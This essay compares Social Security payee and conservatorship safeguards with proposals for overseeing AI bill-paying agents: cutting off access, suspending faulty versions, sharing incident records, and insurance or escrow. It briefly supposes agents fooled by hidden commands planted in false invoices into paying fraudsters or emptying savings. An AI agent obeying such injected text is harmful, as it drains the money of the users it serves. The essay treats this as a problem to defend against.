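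The argument against this is that SSA is taking a second risk with someone else's money. A repayment plan may also leave the beneficiary bearing the loss, because a mother who repays her son from the household budget may have less to spend on his food. SSA's evaluations of such payees every three months protect the beneficiary only if staff do them, and their record of following up on reviews gives little reason to expect that they will.

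SSA should probably keep a close relative as payee if they took a small sum, admit it and are otherwise looking after the beneficiary well. It should then check bank statements instead of relying on interviews. The case for keeping an organisation is much weaker, since the beneficiary is less likely to depend on it for affection or a home.

There is even less reason to give an AI agent a second chance. No child's upbringing depends on keeping a particular version of a model, and another agent could take over the retired woman's bills the same day. She might lose the first agent's record of which companies she uses and what they usually charge, so she should have a copy that another provider can read.

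### Who bears the loss when a payee steals

If a charity serving as payee steals $2,442 from a beneficiary, the median amount in the National Research Council's sample of recorded misuse, SSA must repay her out of its own funds and then try to recover the money from the charity. If the payee who steals it is her nephew, she must usually wait for SSA to recover the money from him, and he may have spent it.

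Since 2004, the law has required SSA to repay the victims of any payee that is an organisation or an individual serving more than 14 beneficiaries, minus anything the payee has already paid back. Congress presumably focused on large payees because SSA supervises them more closely and because one dishonest organisation can steal from hundreds of people at once.

The distinction makes little sense from the victim's side, because the victim loses the same $2,442 whoever stole it. Most payees are relatives, and very few of them can have more than 14 people to look after, so most beneficiaries have no automatic guarantee. The limit also creates an odd gap for residents of group homes. If the owner is payee for 14 residents, the guarantee doesn't cover them until the owner becomes payee for a fifteenth, although residents of the smaller home are no safer.

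SSA must also repay victims of smaller payees if its own negligence in investigating or monitoring the payee led to the misuse. Under its rules, SSA is negligent if it fails to investigate an allegation promptly or to stop paying someone after finding that they had misused benefits. SSA has mishandled thousands of allegations, so quite a few victims could have had a claim. But SSA itself makes the first decision on whether it was negligent, and a victim with dementia is unlikely to know that the rule exists.

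For AI agents, the order of payment is more worth copying than the size limit. SSA repays the charity's victim first and then tries to recover the money from the charity, since it can wait much longer than she can. The size limit should not be copied, because a user of a small start-up's agent is at least as likely to need a guarantee as a user of a famous company's. The start-up may go bankrupt before it repays anyone.

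### Surety bonds

If a conservator with a surety bond steals, a court decides how much is missing and the insurer pays up to the amount of the bond. The insurer can then demand that money from the conservator, so it has a reason to check the conservator's finances before selling the bond. It may turn down a relative with bad credit who would have done the job honestly.

The 2017 model law's standard formula for the size of the bond adds one year's estimated income to the value of the property the conservator controls. It then subtracts the value of property that nobody can withdraw without a court order and of real estate that the conservator cannot sell without the court's specific permission.

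If the retired woman's niece became her conservator and a judge blocked $50,000 of the savings, the formula would give:

$60,000 + (12 × $2,400) − $50,000 = $38,800

Without the blocked account, the bond would have to be $88,800. If the insurer charged 1% of the bond each year, blocking the money would cut the price from $888 to $388. The owner's money normally pays for the bond, so this would save her $500 a year.

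The formula seems designed for courts that notice a theft within about a year. The Minnesota audit described earlier came out 14 months after the end of the year it covered. By then, the niece would have handled 26 months of income, or $62,400, but the bond allows for only $28,800 of it. A court that audits late should require a larger bond or, better, audit sooner.

A judge can change the amount of the bond, accept another way of protecting the money, or decide that the owner does not need the protection of a bond. The model law does not let a judge waive protection entirely for a paid professional, but it exempts regulated trust companies, which have their own capital and supervisors.

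A bond also has to pay out in practice. Ayudando's insurer refused to pay under the company's theft cover, and the dispute held up the victims' money for years. An insurer may argue that the policy excludes thefts by owners, that the company lied on its application, or that someone reported the loss too late. The owner should have money for basic needs while such a dispute is being settled.

### Cutting off an AI agent safely

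Suppose that in one morning the retired woman's bank blocks three attempts by her agent to pay a stranger. The bank should cancel the agent's access within seconds and investigate afterwards. A conservator might reasonably object to losing his position before a hearing, but an AI agent has no job or reputation to lose. If the alarm proves false, the bank can restore access the next day.

How quickly the bank can cut off the agent's access depends on how the agent logs in. An agent with its own digital token loses access when the bank cancels the token. If the agent uses her password, she has to change it, which may also lock out her niece. The bank must also cancel any permission the agent passed to another agent, or the second agent could keep making payments after she dismisses the first.

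Her electricity bill still needs paying. When she sets up the agent, she could sign a backup instruction for the bank itself to pay the eight listed companies for up to 60 days. The bank would pay each company no more than 10% above its usual charge. Her monthly bills total $2,100, so the bank could spend at most $4,620 in two months, which the $10,000 in her bill account would cover even if her income stopped.

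The changeover could cause a double payment if the agent paid the phone company on Monday and the bank paid it again on Wednesday. The bank should check each bill against payments already made for the same period. It also has to deal with payments the agent started that haven't left the account. It can release the ones going to listed companies and cancel the rest.

Banks should practise cancelling an agent's access before they need to, because they won't know whether it works until they have tried it. Once a year, with the customer's permission, the bank could cut off the agent for a day and check that every payment the agent attempts fails and that any bill due that day still gets paid.

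### Suspending every copy of a faulty version

Removing April Parks affects only her own clients, but a fault in an AI agent may affect every user of the same version. The provider therefore has to decide whether to stop every copy.

The right answer depends on whether users have a backup. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts with 15 bills a month each, or about 50,000 bills a day. After an update, the agent starts treating reminder emails as new bills, and 5% of users lose $150 a month each. The losses total $750,000 a month, or $25,000 a day.

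If the provider switches off every agent and nobody else pays the bills, perhaps one bill in ten will be late and cost the user a $30 fee. Users would then lose $150,000 a day, six times what the fault was costing them. If their banks take over the usual payments, suspending the agents costs almost nothing, and the provider should do it at once. These amounts are invented, but a provider without a backup will always have a plausible excuse for leaving a faulty agent running.

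Some faults justify stopping the agent completely, even without a backup. A hidden command that can empty a savings account is one, because losing the savings is far worse than paying a late fee. For the reminder emails, the provider could turn off only the agent's ability to pay bills that arrive by email and let other payments continue.

Restoring the previous version may bring back older faults. In the payment tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 made errors that its successor avoided. The provider should first check whether the older version also has the new problem, particularly if the fault lies in the software around the model, which both versions may share.

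Suspension stops further losses, but the provider still has to repay past ones. It should search every user's log for second payments made after a reminder email, compare them with the original bills, and refund the duplicates. A user who never complained should get the same $150 refund as one who did.

The provider also has a reason to delay switching its agents off, because it loses money and looks bad while they are off. It would be better to decide in advance when payments must stop. For example, if three payments in one day are confirmed to have been caused by the same fault, new payments of that type might stop automatically until an outside auditor has investigated. The faulty payments must be confirmed, or a rival or a prankster could shut the service down with false complaints.

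The provider should reintroduce a corrected version gradually. It could start with 1% of users for a week, with low payment limits, and include volunteers who receive test bills from the auditor. This resembles the checks SSA makes every three months on payees it has kept, except that software can do much of the checking and no interviews are needed.

### Sharing incident records between providers

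Courts in different Minnesota counties did not know what a professional conservator had done in other counties. AI providers could easily repeat that mistake, because several may build agents on the same model, and fraudsters can send the same false invoice to all the providers' customers.

A shared record should let another provider recognise the problem without identifying the person who lost money. For the false roof invoice, it might contain:

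- the date, the amount and the type of loss
- the provider and the model version
- the account number that received the money
- the wording of any hidden command
- whether the provider has fixed the fault, and who confirmed it

Banks could then block the fraudster's account, and other providers could test their own agents with the same invoice. The exact wording of a hidden command should go only to approved testers and providers, since publishing it would help other fraudsters. An honest roofer could also be listed because of a billing dispute, so companies named in a report need a quick way to challenge it.

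Providers will be reluctant to report faults if customers can use the reports to sue them. SSA's local staff left misuse out of the files simply because documenting it took ten hours. A voluntary scheme would probably receive few reports from the companies with the most to hide, so reporting should be compulsory above a certain loss or when the same fault affects several users. Software should fill in most of the form. The penalty for hiding an incident should be larger than what the company would probably lose by admitting it.

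### Finding the money to repay users

The bond formula would be expensive for a popular agent. If each of 100,000 users had the retired woman's finances, the provider would need $3.88 billion of cover. At a premium of 1% a year, each user would pay $388 to insure against losses that may average only a dollar or two. A shared fund makes more sense, because the agents are unlikely to all take everything they can reach.

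If one in a thousand of a provider's 100,000 users loses $900 in a year, the fund will need about $90,000 to repay them. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely be much above $110,000. But if a single false invoice fools the agents of 5% of users and each user loses $900, the provider will owe $4.5 million, 50 times the normal yearly cost. An insurer that prices the risk as if all losses were independent could run out of money in an afternoon. The policy needs enough capital to cover one bad shared fault, and bank limits to keep the fault from becoming worse.

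Escrow avoids some losses without insurance. A third party holds the money until the user confirms that she has received what she paid for. If the $900 for the roof had gone into escrow for ten days, the retired woman could have seen that the roof was unchanged and taken her money back. Escrow works less well for electricity, which she has already used by the time the bill arrives, and for investments, where the agent has to send the money before anyone knows the outcome. Sellers would also want protection from customers who falsely deny receiving the goods.

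The Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers proposed in 2026, combines escrow with insurance. It treats an agent's work differently depending on whether the user risks only the agent's fee or also has to hand over money for the agent to use.

If she pays an agent to write a letter, the fee stays in escrow until someone has checked the letter. If the agent needs $900 of her money to pay a roofer, an underwriter first estimates the risk and sets a price for covering it. The underwriter may also require the provider to put up collateral, which the provider loses if the agent fails. The parties agree beforehand on what counts as a failure and how much compensation is due. The agent then gets the money, and if it fails in one of the agreed ways, the underwriter repays her.

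This has an advantage over a lawsuit, because she would need to show only that an agreed type of failure had happened, not whether the model, the provider's software or her own instructions were to blame. She could also judge the agent's risk from the price, which would be a better guide than most advertisements. Before profit and expenses, cover for her $2,100 of monthly bills would cost $2.10 if the agent lost 0.1% of the money it handled, and $21 if it lost 1%.

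The scheme's designers tested it in a simulation, so their results depend on the failure rates, prices and behaviour they assumed. Real underwriters would have to estimate those rates for agents whose models change every few months. Underwriters who guess too low may be unable to pay claims, while those who guess too high will drive away careful users and keep the riskiest ones, which pushes the price up further.

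Some failures would also be hard to define in advance. "Paid the same bill twice" is clear enough for a contract, but "chose a phone plan that was not in her interest" would lead to long legal disputes. The underwriter should not decide such a claim, because it has to pay if the claim succeeds.

Compensation schemes like this also depend on somebody making a claim. If the retired woman didn't notice that her agent was overpaying, the underwriter would record those months as a success. The checking service that compares her bank's records with the original bills should therefore be able to start a claim for her. If it finds that the agent paid $150 twice, the second $150 should return to her account automatically, with a line in her monthly statement explaining the refund.
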